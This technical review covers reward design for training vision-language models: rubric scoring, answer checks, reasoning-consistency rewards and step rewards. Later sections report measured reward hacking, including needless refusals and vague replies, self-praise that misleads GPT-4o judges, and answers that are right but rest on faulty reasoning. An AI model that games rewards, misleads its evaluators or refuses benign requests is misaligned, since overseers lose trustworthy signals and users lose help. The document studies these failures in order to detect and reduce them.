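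| C: five wrong characters, no explanation | 1 | 0.90 → 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | −0.10 |
| D: wrong delay, otherwise perfect | 0 | 1.00 → 1 | 1 | 5.0 | 0 | −1.58 |

The gate gives D a reward of 0. Without it, D would score higher than C, because D's perfect quotation and good explanation would outweigh its wrong delay. If the reward checked only the delay, A, B and C would all get the same advantage of +0.58, and the policy would learn nothing from the differences between them.

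Rescaling and gating can also interact badly. Suppose a question asks for copies of two 100-character notices, and a response gets one character wrong in each. If the other responses in the group copy both notices perfectly, each of its 0.99 scores becomes 0.5. The response now has two partly satisfied essential criteria, so its reward is 0, the same as if it had made up both notices. Rescaling can also let the best of three poor responses pass the gate, because scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 become 0, 0.25 and 0.5. Both results follow from the published equations. They affect only graded checks, and Yu and colleagues don't report how often such cases occur.

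### Training the scoring model

The scoring model has to follow a long rubric and produce output that code can read. To train it, Yu and colleagues had several frontier models score sample responses and used the median score for each criterion as the label. They then used reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward for valid format, correctly extracted values and correct scores. R1-Reward and UnifiedReward-Think used labelled verdicts similarly.

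The table gives accuracy on 1,000 held-out examples with about three criteria each. About 61% of the criteria had a fixed check.

| Scoring model | Extracted values | Judge's scores | All criteria | Responses with every criterion right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 91.5% | 77.0% | 71.7% | 51.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.1% | 91.4% | 94.3% | 85.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 96.3% | 93.1% | 95.0% | 87.3% |

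Supervised fine-tuning provided most of the improvement, partly because the untrained model often chose the wrong check or scored a criterion itself instead of extracting a value. Even after training, the model scores at least one criterion wrongly in about one response in eight. Extraction is more accurate than judging, which supports using fixed checks where possible, although the two kinds of criterion may not be equally hard. These figures measure agreement with frontier models, so any mistake that most of those models share would count as correct.

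### Comparison with answer-only rewards

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, on three public datasets. For each dataset, they compared RLR³ with a reward that checks only the final answer. The scores are averages over 15 benchmarks, on which the model averaged 73.5 before this training.

| Training data | Answer-only reward | RLR³ | Difference | Benchmarks where RLR³ was higher / lower |
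|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 | +1.3 | 10 / 4 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 | +1.7 | 12 / 2 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 | +0.8 | 9 / 6 |

RLR³ did better than the answer-only reward on all three datasets, but the answer-only reward alone produced 63% to 83% of RLR³'s gain. The abstract emphasises that RLR³'s best improvement, 4.7 points, is larger than the 4.3-point gap between Alibaba's own instruction-following and reasoning versions of the model. The answer-only reward came close to that gap, with a gain of 3.9 points.

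The results on individual benchmarks are less consistent. RLR³'s lead on CountBenchQA, a test of counting, was 5.9 points with ViRL, 0.6 with OpenMMR and 4.3 with DeepVision. On DynaMath, RLR³ was 4.3 points ahead with ViRL but 3.6 behind with DeepVision. Swings this large suggest a lot of noise, although differences between the datasets could explain some of them.

Checkpoint selection adds to the uncertainty. Yu and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps, saved the model every 100 steps, and reported the checkpoint with the best average on the 15 test benchmarks. This makes both methods look better than they would on new tests. It doesn't clearly favour RLR³, because both methods had the same number of checkpoints to choose from, and the answer-only runs tended to get worse late in training, so a developer who used the last checkpoint might see a larger difference. With one reported run for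 each setting, a lead of 0.8 points is weak evidence by itself, but the consistent direction across three datasets is more convincing.

The two methods may also have used different questions. Yu and colleagues turned many multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, reducing the multiple-choice share of ViRL from 31.8% to 8.8%. They then kept only questions on which the untrained model failed an essential criterion at least once in eight tries, leaving 9,551 of ViRL's 38,870. They call the comparison controlled and say the original datasets were shared, but they don't explicitly say that the answer-only runs used the same converted and filtered questions. If those runs used the originals, lucky guesses and groups with tied rewards would have put them at a disadvantage unrelated to rubrics.

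In Yu and colleagues' results, RLR³'s lead was largest on OpenMMR and smallest on DeepVision. However, they write that it was smallest on OpenMMR, and suggest that this is because OpenMMR has many visual puzzles. They may have confused the two names, since elsewhere they describe DeepVision as the dataset with visual puzzles. The explanation would make sense for DeepVision, because a model that writes a rubric for a puzzle has only the final answer and may not be able to list the intermediate observations that lead to it.

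Yu and colleagues didn't train policies without the gate, without the rescaling or with a judge for every criterion, so the improvement could come from the extra criteria or from the way RLR³ combines them. Rubrics also require work that an answer check avoids. Several frontier models have to draft criteria for every question, and a language model has to read all 1,024 responses in each step (128 questions with eight responses each).

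### Testing the scoring model with bad responses

Yu and colleagues tested the fixed checks separately in an audit of the scoring model. They used 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 deliberately bad ones written by a language model. The bad responses are of four kinds: some discuss the problem but give no final answer, some are off-topic, some are plausible but wrong, and some contain tricks that had fooled the scoring model in earlier tests. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary responses, then the false-positive rate for each kind of bad response, which is how often the scoring model gave undeserved credit.

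| Setting | Ordinary responses | No final answer | Off-topic | Plausible but wrong | Tricks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLR³ | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Targets visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No fixed checks | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Removing the fixed checks made almost no difference on ordinary responses, but it raised false positives on responses without a final answer from 11.5% to 15.1%. Tests on ordinary responses alone would have missed this benefit of the checks. Each kind of bad response had 250 examples with about three criteria each, so the increase is small, at most about 30 criteria, but false positives increased for all four kinds of bad response.

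In one example, the question is which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. The response describes the process at length and mentions a "main heat exchange vessel", but never names the boiler. When the model was used to extract the answer, it found none, so the text check gave 0. When the same model was used as a judge, it wrote that the response didn't use the word "boiler", but still gave full credit because the description matched. In another example, the question is which book in a price list is cheapest. The response surrounds the prices with irrelevant integrals and never names a book, but the judge again gave full credit.

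These examples resemble the vague answers that fooled the judges in *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking*. In both cases, trying to extract a specific value reveals that the answer is missing. But extraction isn't a complete defence, because a language model still does it. On the trick responses, RLR³ gave undeserved credit on 21.4% of the criteria with fixed checks, compared with 13.7% of those scored by the judge. One trick is to reason correctly but then choose a wrong final answer, in which case the extractor may sometimes copy the right value from the reasoning.

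The audit's percentages don't predict how often a policy would get undeserved credit in training, since a language model wrote the bad responses. A policy might never produce most of them, or it might learn to repeat one that earns credit. Hiding the image can also let false claims go undetected. If a response about the departure board includes a made-up platform change, no criterion covers that claim, and a model that can't see the board can't tell that it is false.

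## Correct answers with faulty reasoning

Suppose a bar chart shows a company's sales rising from 40 million dollars in 2023 to 60 million in 2024. The question is by what percentage sales grew, and the stored answer is 50. One response reads both bars correctly and calculates (60 − 40)/40 = 50%. Another misreads the axis scale, reads the bars as 20 and 30, and calculates (30 − 20)/20 = 50%. The code extracts 50 from both and gives each a reward of 1. If other responses in the group are wrong, GRPO reinforces the misread values as strongly as the correct ones.

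Another response might read the bars correctly, divide by the wrong year, conclude that sales grew by 33%, and then give 50 as its final answer. It would also receive a reward of 1. A reader can catch this contradiction from the text alone, but needs the image to catch the other response's misread axis.

*CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example with both faults. The image shows a kangaroo inside a circle and a square but outside a triangle. A policy trained on answers alone reasoned that the kangaroo was in the square and the triangle but not the circle. It then contradicted this reasoning by choosing the correct option, "in the circle and the square".

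### How often the trace and the answer disagree

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, used a judge model to measure contradictions between reasoning and final answers. The judge extracts the final answer and the conclusion that the reasoning trace supports, then compares them, ignoring differences such as a missing unit. Responses without a valid answer don't count as inconsistent. The main score is accuracy minus the share of responses that are correct but inconsistent.

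Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on answers alone raised its accuracy from 49.0% to 53.6% on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. The training used the ViRL dataset, with eight responses per question. However, the share of responses that were correct but inconsistent rose from 1.7% to 6.2%, so the share that were both correct and consistent hardly changed (47.3% before and 47.4% after). Counting wrong answers too, inconsistency rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140.

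On multiple-choice questions, the trace typically reached one answer and the response then picked a different option, sometimes the nearest one. An answer check encourages this because a guess sometimes earns a reward, while stating that no option fits never does.

The judge can't match a letter to an option that appears only in the image, and it sometimes treats a provisional answer as the conclusion. These errors probably can't explain a threefold rise in inconsistent responses, but the effect of training varies. In a separate comparison in the same paper, training on ViRL left 8.2% of responses inconsistent, while training on text-only arithmetic problems lowered the figure from 5.0% to 3.4%.

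Other teams have found the same problem. Cao and colleagues trained four models on spatial questions, mathematics and puzzles, and found that inconsistency persisted throughout training and often grew. *GRPO-CARE* reports correct answers reached through flawed reasoning on video tasks.

### Ranking only the correct responses

Jia and colleagues keep the answer check and add a ranking of the responses that pass it. A text-only judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, receives all the correct responses to a question at once and sorts them by the quality of their reasoning, with ties allowed. If $n$ responses are correct, one that ranks above $b$ others and ties with $c$ gets the score

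$$s = \frac{b + c/2}{n - 1}$$

Its reward is 1 plus the difference between $s$ and the average score of the correct responses. Wrong responses get 0, and a response that is the only correct one gets 1. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, and the judge puts A first, B and C level, and D last:

| Response | Score | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | +1.79 | +1 |
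| B and C | 0.5 | 1 | +0.89 | +1 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Four wrong responses | – | 0 | −0.89 | −1 |

The update no longer reinforces D, but it still favours D over a wrong answer. Unlike an answer check, the ranking also provides a training signal when all eight responses are correct. A judge's mistake would do the most harm in this case. If the judge wrongly ranks one response below seven tied ones, that response gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as a single wrong answer among seven right ones.

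The next table compares the ranking with two other additions to the answer reward. In one, the same judge scores each response separately from 0 to 1. In the other, a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps, checks each step against the image. The figures are percentages.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct but inconsistent | Correct and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 49.0 | 1.7 | 47.3 |
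| Answers only | 53.6 | 6.2 | 47.4 |
| Answers and step scores | 49.1 | 2.3 | 46.8 |
| Answers and separate judge scores | 53.8 | 1.5 | 52.3 |
| Answers and group ranking | 55.9 | 1.2 | 54.7 |

Ranking gave the best result on every measure, but its 7.3-point lead over answer-only training in the last column partly reflects when training stopped. The answer-only run peaked at about 51.2% after 20 to 30 steps, so stopping there would have halved the gap.

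The accuracy gain came entirely from multiple-choice questions, where ranking scored 58.7% and answer-only training scored 55.8%. Both scored 44.7% on open-ended questions. This fits the idea that ranking discourages lucky guesses, which are rare on open-ended questions.

Ranking needs one judge call per question instead of eight. It also seems less noisy. When Jia and colleagues scored the same responses four times, the average variance of the reward was 0.016 with ranking and 0.026 with separate scoring. Part of that difference may exist only because the ranking term is always 0 for a wrong response.

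However, the judge doesn't receive the image. It could detect that the two chart responses report different sales figures, but it couldn't determine which figures were right.

### Checking intermediate steps

The process reward model receives the image, but adding its scores lowered accuracy by 4.5 points compared with rewarding answers alone. The model accepts or rejects each step, and the total reward is the answer reward plus the fraction of steps accepted. Jia and colleagues suggest that the policy's responses drifted away from the kind the process reward model had learned to score. The formula may also have contributed, because it gives a reward of 1 both to a wrong response whose steps are all accepted and to a correct response whose steps are all rejected.

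*Beyond Final Answers* (2026) found that when a reward simply adds together scores for format, accuracy and reasoning, a policy can raise its accuracy by guessing while writing very little reasoning.

Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, avoid both a learned judge and this kind of addition. They start from an existing dataset of worked solutions with a label for each step, and keep the steps marked correct. The policy must put a result in a box at the end of every step. Code then goes through these results in order and looks for each one among the reference results, using rules for numbers, symbols and short text. Each reference result can match only once. The reward is

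$$R = 0.10\,F + 0.25\,C + 0.75\,C\,S\,(1 + 0.15\,K)$$

$F$ is 1 for correct formatting, $C$ is 1 for a correct final answer, $K$ is 1 if the last step agrees with that answer, and $S$ is the share of the response's steps that match. Because $C$ multiplies the step term, good steps add nothing to the reward if the answer is wrong.

Suppose the reference results for the chart are 40, 60 and 50. The rule then gives these rewards to well-formatted responses:

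| Step results | Final answer | Share matched | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 60, 50 | 50 | 3/3 | 1.21 |
| 20, 30, 50 | 50 | 1/3 | 0.64 |
| 40, 60, 20, 50 | 50 | 3/4 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 50 | 1/1 | 1.21 |
| 40, 60, 33 | 33 | 2/3 | 0.10 |

The rule catches the misread axis, which a text-only judge would miss. But it also penalises the third response for calculating the difference of 20 as a separate step. Li and colleagues acknowledge that valid alternative solutions can lose credit. The fourth response shows that the rule shares a weakness with the detection reward in Visual-RFT. $S$ covers only the steps in the response, so a policy can get full marks by skipping the readings and writing only the last step.

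Scoring needs no extra model calls, although someone has to supply the labelled steps. The full recipe also includes supervised fine-tuning and exercises in judging and correcting solutions. It raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 50.8% to 54.4% at 2 billion parameters, from 60.3% to 64.4% at 4 billion, and from 66.2% to 70.6% at 8 billion. Li and colleagues didn't train a version without the step reward or one with answers only, so the results don't show how much the step matching helps.

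### Rewarding correct visual facts

A reward can also check only what the policy reads from the image. Rubrics allow this by listing intermediate facts as criteria, and other methods include this check when training perception.

In *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied the effect on two artificial tasks, Sudoku and graph colouring (giving connected points different colours). The policy first transcribes the image, then solves the puzzle from its transcription, so code can check each part exactly. The answer reward correlated strongly with correct reasoning (0.65 to 1.00) but less with correct transcription (0.34 to 0.43), so training on the answer alone gives a weaker signal for perception than for reasoning.

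With the best of several weights, replacing part of the answer reward with a reward for a perfect transcription raised final accuracy by 2.0 to 6.0 points in three of four settings and lowered it by 1.6 points in the fourth. Giving transcription more weight generally improved perception but worsened reasoning.

Ordinary photographs have no perfect transcription to check against, so developers need a substitute for an exact transcription check. On graph colouring with a Qwen model, answer-only training scored 18.8%. Adding the exact check raised the score to 22.4%, and using Gemini 3 Flash to judge the transcription instead gave 21.0%. When the policy assessed its own transcription by solving the puzzle once from the text, the score was 18.4%. On real images, a reward from a larger vision-language model raised scores by 1.3 points on MathVerse and 0.9 on MMMU-Pro, but made no difference on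 HallusionBench, a test of visual errors.

In *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, Cho, Park and Park (2026) ask the policy separate questions about each geometry diagram, such as what length is marked on a side. A language model writes these questions and their answers in advance. The reward for answering them correctly updates only the policy's vision encoder, while the reward for the final answer to the problem updates its projector and language model. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 37.2% over seven benchmarks with this method and 35.2% with ordinary GRPO. When both rewards updated every part of the model, the average was 34.0%.

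In the same paper, a model retrained with Perception-R1, an earlier method that rewards agreement with annotated visual facts, averaged 34.8%, slightly below ordinary GRPO. Rewarding visual facts therefore does not guarantee better answers. The new method samples 12 responses to every checklist question as well as 12 to the problem itself, and this extra sampling may account for some of its gain.

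### Using the policy's confidence

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PDCR*, score each step by how much it raises the policy's own probability of the reference answer. If $a^*$ is that answer, $q$ the image and question, and $h_1, \dots, h_k$ the first $k$ steps, the gain from step $k$ is

$$g_k = \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid q, h_1, \dots, h_k) - \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid q, h_1, \dots, h_{k-1})$$

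In the chart example, suppose the probability of the answer 50 is 10% at first, 20% after the policy reads one bar and 60% after it reads the other. The gains in log probability are $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ and $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. Each step's score is its own gain plus a discounted sum of the later gains.

An earlier method for text models rescales all the scores in a group together, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Yoon and colleagues argue that this works poorly with images, because only about 31% of the steps in a labelled sample were perception steps, which describe the image. For example, if perception scores run from 0.2 to 0.6 and reasoning scores from −1 to 3, joint rescaling squeezes the perception scores into the range 0.30 to 0.40. PDCR rescales the two kinds separately, so each runs from 0 to 1.

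To identify which steps read information from the image, the code compares each step's probability given the real image with its probability given a blank white one. "The 2023 bar reaches 40" should be much more likely with the real image, while "(60 − 40)/40 = 0.5" should be about equally likely with either. The code then chooses the threshold that divides the steps into the two most compact groups. The resulting classification matched the labels for 76.2% of steps.

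The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks. In the second row, the policy resamples until a group contains both right and wrong answers.

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.6 | 51.5 |
| GRPO without tied groups | 44.1 | 52.0 |
| Confidence reward, steps rescaled together | 44.4 | 52.2 |
| Confidence reward, steps split at random | 44.1 | 52.3 |
| Confidence reward, perception and reasoning split | 45.2 | 52.9 |

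Separating perception from reasoning improved on the confidence reward by 0.7 to 0.8 points. The random split helped little or not at all, which is evidence that the kind of step matters. The method needs no judge or labelled steps, but the extra passes through the policy mean that each training step takes a little over 1.5 times as much compute as a GRPO step. The trained model writes shorter traces, so it takes less compute to run.

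This reward can still give credit for a misreading. If the policy reads the bars as 20 and 30, the probability of 50 may rise just as it would with the right values, because both pairs lead to 50. The rescaled scores are also never negative, so a bad step gets less encouragement than a good one, but only the answer reward can discourage it.

### Whether scoring the trace costs accuracy

A developer who cares only about final answers has reason not to score the reasoning trace. A judge's score adds noise to the reward, and the policy can learn to write plausible reasoning that has little to do with how it reached the answer. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies shortcuts involving visual evidence when rewards are imperfect.

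Making the answer more consistent with the reasoning can also make it less accurate. Cao and colleagues found that when the reasoning trace and the answer disagreed, the answer was right more often than the trace's conclusion. A policy can resolve such a disagreement by changing a correct answer to match faulty reasoning.

One experiment tested a consistency reward from a small text classifier on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One version added this reward to the answer reward before computing advantages, and the other computed a separate advantage for each reward and then combined the advantages. Each table cell gives accuracy, with the inconsistency rate in brackets.

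| Benchmark | Answers only | Rewards added | Separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench | 77.8 (8.1) | 76.1 (1.2) | 78.2 (7.4) |
| MathVision | 13.0 (15.8) | 14.1 (10.6) | 17.0 (8.3) |
| MathVista | 67.9 (9.9) | 68.1 (0.5) | 69.3 (6.5) |
| PuzzleVQA | 76.1 (16.3) | 75.3 (0.6) | 76.6 (3.4) |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 31.3 (12.5) | 30.8 (3.3) | 31.8 (2.5) |

Adding the rewards together almost eliminated inconsistency on three benchmarks, but accuracy fell on three of the five. Late in training, most responses in a group are equally correct, so small differences in consistency can determine the whole update. Computing a separate advantage for each reward, and giving consistency less weight, raised accuracy on all five. The large gain on MathVision is weak evidence, because the baseline accuracy is only about half of what Jia and colleagues measured for the untrained model.

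Replacing the classifier with GPT-4o-mini, a more capable judge, reduced inconsistency on CVBench to 6.0%, but it also reduced accuracy to 75.3%, lower than with answer-only training. The share of responses that were consistent but wrong rose to 22.1%, from 19.0% with the classifier.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) found a similar conflict in training for video editing. When the process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The policy used up its interaction budget in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% under outcome-only training. Gradually reducing the weight brought the average score on three of the four task types back to 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from outcome-only training.

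The next table compares what each repair requires and how it changes average accuracy relative to answer-only GRPO in the same paper. The papers use different models and tests, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the added reward scores | Extra work during training | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, ranked together | One judge call per question | +2.3 |
| Each response separately | One judge call per response | +0.2 |
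| Each step, with the image | Process reward model on every step | −4.5 |
| Consistency, added to the answer reward | Small classifier on every response | −0.3 |
| Consistency, with a separate advantage | Small classifier on every response | +1.4 |
| Visual facts, updating the whole model | Extra questions about each image | −1.2 |
| Visual facts, updating the vision encoder | Extra questions about each image | +2.0 |
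| Gain in confidence, by kind of step (7B) | Extra passes through the policy | +1.4 |
| Matches with reference steps | Rule checks only | No answer-only run |

The objection holds for several simple designs, which lowered accuracy. Better designs limit how far the trace reward can override the answer reward, and they raise accuracy by about 1 to 2 points. That gain may not justify using a judge if people read only the answer. The case for a judge is much stronger if they rely on the explanation, since ranking cut correct but inconsistent responses from 6.2% to 1.2% without losing accuracy.

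### Choosing questions that require the image

A developer can also leave the reward unchanged and choose questions that a policy can't answer correctly if it misreads the image. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, show that training on ordinary questions can improve accuracy without improving how well a model reads images. They trained models on geometry problems with every image replaced by a plain grey one, then tested them with the real images. The 3-billion-parameter model achieved 52% of the gain from normal training, and the 7-billion-parameter model achieved 78%. In two longer runs with real images, benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%, while accuracy at locating named points in pairs of plots fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

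They then generated plots of labelled points and asked questions such as "What is the x-coordinate of the lowest point?" Each plot was paired with another that had the same question, and in some pairs the lowest point had moved, which changed the answer. Without the image, the untrained 7B model answered only 0.3% of the questions correctly. Training used plots with 8 or 12 points and rewarded only the answer and the format. On new plots with 20 points, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training on grey images produced almost none of this gain.

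Ye and colleagues updated only the language model, so the frozen vision encoder must already have supplied enough information to find the points. The skill also transferred to coordinate tasks they built separately, though it may not extend to photographs. For charts, a small change to the question can have the same effect. If the sales question asked for the increase in dollars, the response that misread the axis would answer $10 million instead of $20 million, and the ordinary answer check would reject it.

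## Measured cases of reward hacking

Reward can rise because the policy is improving at the task or because it is exploiting a flaw in the reward. To tell which is happening, researchers need a separate measure of quality that is not used in training. Yao and colleagues (2026) use such a measure in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* to compare rewards, model sizes and training algorithms. Most of their rewards are fixed rules, but other experiments have measured how policies exploit learned reward models.

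### Rewards for answering or refusing

In the main task, the policy receives an image and a request, and should answer benign requests and refuse risky ones. Yao and colleagues drew the examples from existing safety benchmarks. A large language model labelled the risk of each request and wrote a reference response, which is a short refusal for risky requests.

The policies were Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each was trained with supervised fine-tuning on 2,439 examples, then with GRPO on 649, using eight responses per request and a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.04$. The test set has 320 requests. A second version of the data adds ambiguous requests.

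The names of the rewards are easy to misread. "Outcome-only" usually means a reward for a correct final answer, but here it means a check on the form of the response. The code searches for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" or "unable to" and looks up a score that depends on the risk label. It never reads the reference response. The "answer-aware" reward is closer to an answer match, and it includes a similar score for refusing or answering:

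| Request | Outcome-only: refuse | Outcome-only: answer | Answer-aware: refuse | Answer-aware: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

Yao and colleagues deliberately made the outcome-only reward favour refusal. When the policy cannot classify a request as risky or benign, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering if the chance of risk is above one in three. About 36% of the training requests are risky, so a policy that refused everything would get slightly more reward than one that answered everything. GRPO weakens this incentive because it divides by the standard deviation, which makes a risky request count no more than a benign one, but the policy still has an incentive to refuse ambiguous requests.

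The reward also subtracts 0.01 for each word and adds 0.1 if the response has more than five words. When no response to a benign request is a refusal, the rewards differ mainly because of length. A vague six-word reply gets 1.54 and a correct 60-word answer gets 1.00, so GRPO reinforces the vague reply.

The answer-aware reward keeps these length terms, halves the score $b$ from the table, and adds credit for the share $c$ of the reference's words that appear in the response:

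$$R = 0.5\,b + 3\sqrt{c} + \text{length and repetition terms}$$

This is still only word matching. If the reference is "The cable is damaged and should be replaced", the response "The cable is not damaged and should not be replaced" contains every word of it and gets the full 3 points.

### Four measures of failure

The evaluator is Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model from the same family as the policies. It receives the image, the request, the risk label and the reference response, and its judgements give four measures:

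- The hacking rate is the share of the trained policy's responses that the evaluator labels as hacking, for example because they refuse needlessly or give a generic answer that ignores the request.
- The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share, but only among requests where the training reward scores the new response above the one the model gave before reinforcement learning.
- The gap (ROG) is the average change in the evaluator's score, from 0 to 10, between the old response and the new one.
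- The worse rate is the share of requests for which that score fell.

In a hypothetical set of 100 responses, 30 show reward hacking, so the hacking rate is 30%. The training reward rose for 60 of the 100, and 24 of those 60 show hacking, so the newly rewarded failure rate is 40%. Hacking is therefore more common among responses whose reward rose than in the full set.

Yao and colleagues found this pattern with the outcome-only reward and concluded that reinforcement learning creates new failures. The pattern is good evidence that the reward favours bad responses. But the measure doesn't show whether the old response also exploited the reward, so some of these failures may be old ones that now score higher.

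### Effects of the reward and model size

The first three columns of results below show hacking rates on clearly benign or risky requests. The last two columns are for the answer-aware reward. The "visual keywords" reward adds a check on visual evidence to the answer-aware reward.

| Policy | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Visual keywords | Worse rate | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
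| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | 40.0% | +0.21 |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 35.3% | +0.48 |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 41.7% | +0.01 |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | 26.4% | +0.22 |

Rewards that compared the response with a reference, even crudely, reduced hacking at every model size. Larger models also hacked less, but at 32 billion parameters the outcome-only reward still left 54.9% of responses worse than before reinforcement learning, compared with 26.4% for the answer-aware reward.

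Since the hacking rate in that outcome-only run was 18.3%, at least a third of all responses got worse in ways that the evaluator didn't label as hacking. The length penalty may be partly responsible, because a shorter answer can address the request and still be less helpful.

A developer who tracks only the average score can miss this damage. The 8B model's average hardly changed with the answer-aware reward, but 42% of its responses got worse.

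Adding ambiguous requests raised the answer-aware hacking rate from 25.5% to 30.6% for the smallest model and from 11.9% to 15.8% for the largest. The outcome-only reward produced rates of up to 48.1%.

Yao and colleagues also trained on questions about charts. A reward that scored only format rose 4.7-fold during training, while accuracy rose 1.1-fold. The ratios exaggerate the contrast, since accuracy can't exceed 100% and a model that starts above about 21% therefore can't improve 4.7-fold. Still, the policy gained most of the extra reward without getting much better at reading charts.

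A separate stress test compared training algorithms using a reward that gave +5 to one exact refusal sentence and −1 to an ordinary short answer, whatever the request. GRPO resisted the refusal shortcut best, while RLOO remained vulnerable. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, resisted it much better at 8 billion parameters than at 2 billion.

GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which may explain part of the difference. If one response in eight finds the sentence and the rest get −1, that response's advantage is 2.65 under GRPO and 6 under RLOO. But a method that resists the shortcut here is failing to maximise the reward, so the same division could slow learning when the reward is sound.

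### Two ways to check visual evidence

For the visual-keyword reward, a vision-language model first wrote a list of what each image shows, with about 19 entries on average. A response gains credit for mentioning these entries and loses credit for content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference response.

Adding this check for visual evidence raised the hacking rate by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points at each of the four model sizes. Each increase is only 7 to 11 of the 320 responses, but chance is a less likely explanation because the rate rose at every size. A policy can satisfy the check by naming objects without using them to answer. For example, if someone asks how to store the knives in a kitchen photograph, a needless refusal that mentions knives still gets some credit.

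On chart questions, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a judge model, Qwen3-VL-235B. The judge gave a response 2 points if the image supported its main claims, 0.5 if the image partly supported them and −2 if it didn't. This change lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%.

They conclude that visual evidence helps only when the check is reliable. They describe the two experiments as differing only in the check, but the tasks differ too. The results show that a keyword check can increase hacking on safety questions and that a judge can reduce it on charts. The results don't show that a judge would have reduced hacking on the safety questions, where deciding whether a refusal is justified takes more than checking visible facts. Training on the same safety questions with each check would test that.

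### A model in place of human evaluators

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their hacking rates may reflect the evaluator's biases, because they relied on a model instead of large-scale human annotation. The chart result is the most exposed to this problem because Qwen3-VL-235B supplied part of the training reward and also served as the evaluator, so the policy may have learned what this model accepts.

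The answer-aware reward has a milder version of the same advantage. It rewards words from reference responses written by a language model, and the evaluator compares test responses with references from the same source. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning to write like the references.

The scores for old and new responses could also be biased, because the evaluator always receives the old response first and the prompt identifies which response came from the trained policy. A preference for either position or label would shift all the worse rates, but it would affect comparisons between rewards less because every reward gets the same treatment. A modest bias would also not easily explain the fall from 42.6% to 25.5%, and needless refusals are among the easier failures to recognise.

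Giving the evaluator a reference response probably helps a lot. Zhou (2026) found in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that text judges with no reference tended to reward plausibility. A judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers even when told to work out the answer again. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before giving a verdict.

Using several judges was much less effective. Judges from other model families also accepted wrong answers that a policy had learned to produce for one judge, and a panel that required all three families to agree still accepted 55% of them. A second judge is therefore a weak check on the first unless it has a reference or solves the problem itself.

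### Self-praise under a learned reward

A learned reward model can be vulnerable to responses that argue for their own quality. In *Generative RLHF-V*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a generative reward model on human preferences and used it to train vision-language models. The reward model compares every pair of responses in a group, in both orders, and each response's reward is its average score across these comparisons.

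In one experiment on reward hacking, both the reward model and the policy were trained for five passes over the data instead of the usual two. The policy began to praise its own answers. When asked to name a landmark in a photograph, it identified Diamond Head in Hawaii, then added that its answer was comprehensive and met the highest standards of accuracy.

The praise also raised the policy's scores on two public benchmarks that use GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o often repeated the policy's claims about itself in its assessments. When Zhou, Ji and colleagues removed the praise by hand and rescored the responses, the policy scored below one with normal training, so the extra training had made the underlying answers worse.

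They suspect that over-training weakened the reward model's ability to read text in images, so it relied more on what the response claimed. Over-training may make the problem worse, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the responses' text also misled GPT-4o, which hadn't been over-trained. The ordinary 3-billion-parameter judge that Xing and colleagues tested on captions also rewarded long passages unrelated to the image.

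### More successes and more failures

Hacking can also increase while the policy improves at the task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The policies were diffusion models that output movements, not vision-language models. Their reward came from Robometer, a learned model that estimates success from eight camera frames and the instruction. The simulator recorded which drawer opened, providing both an exact measure of success and an exact reward for comparison.

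Before this training, the policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1% it failed but pulled the upper drawer further open. The table gives the change in each figure, in percentage points:

| Reward in training | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
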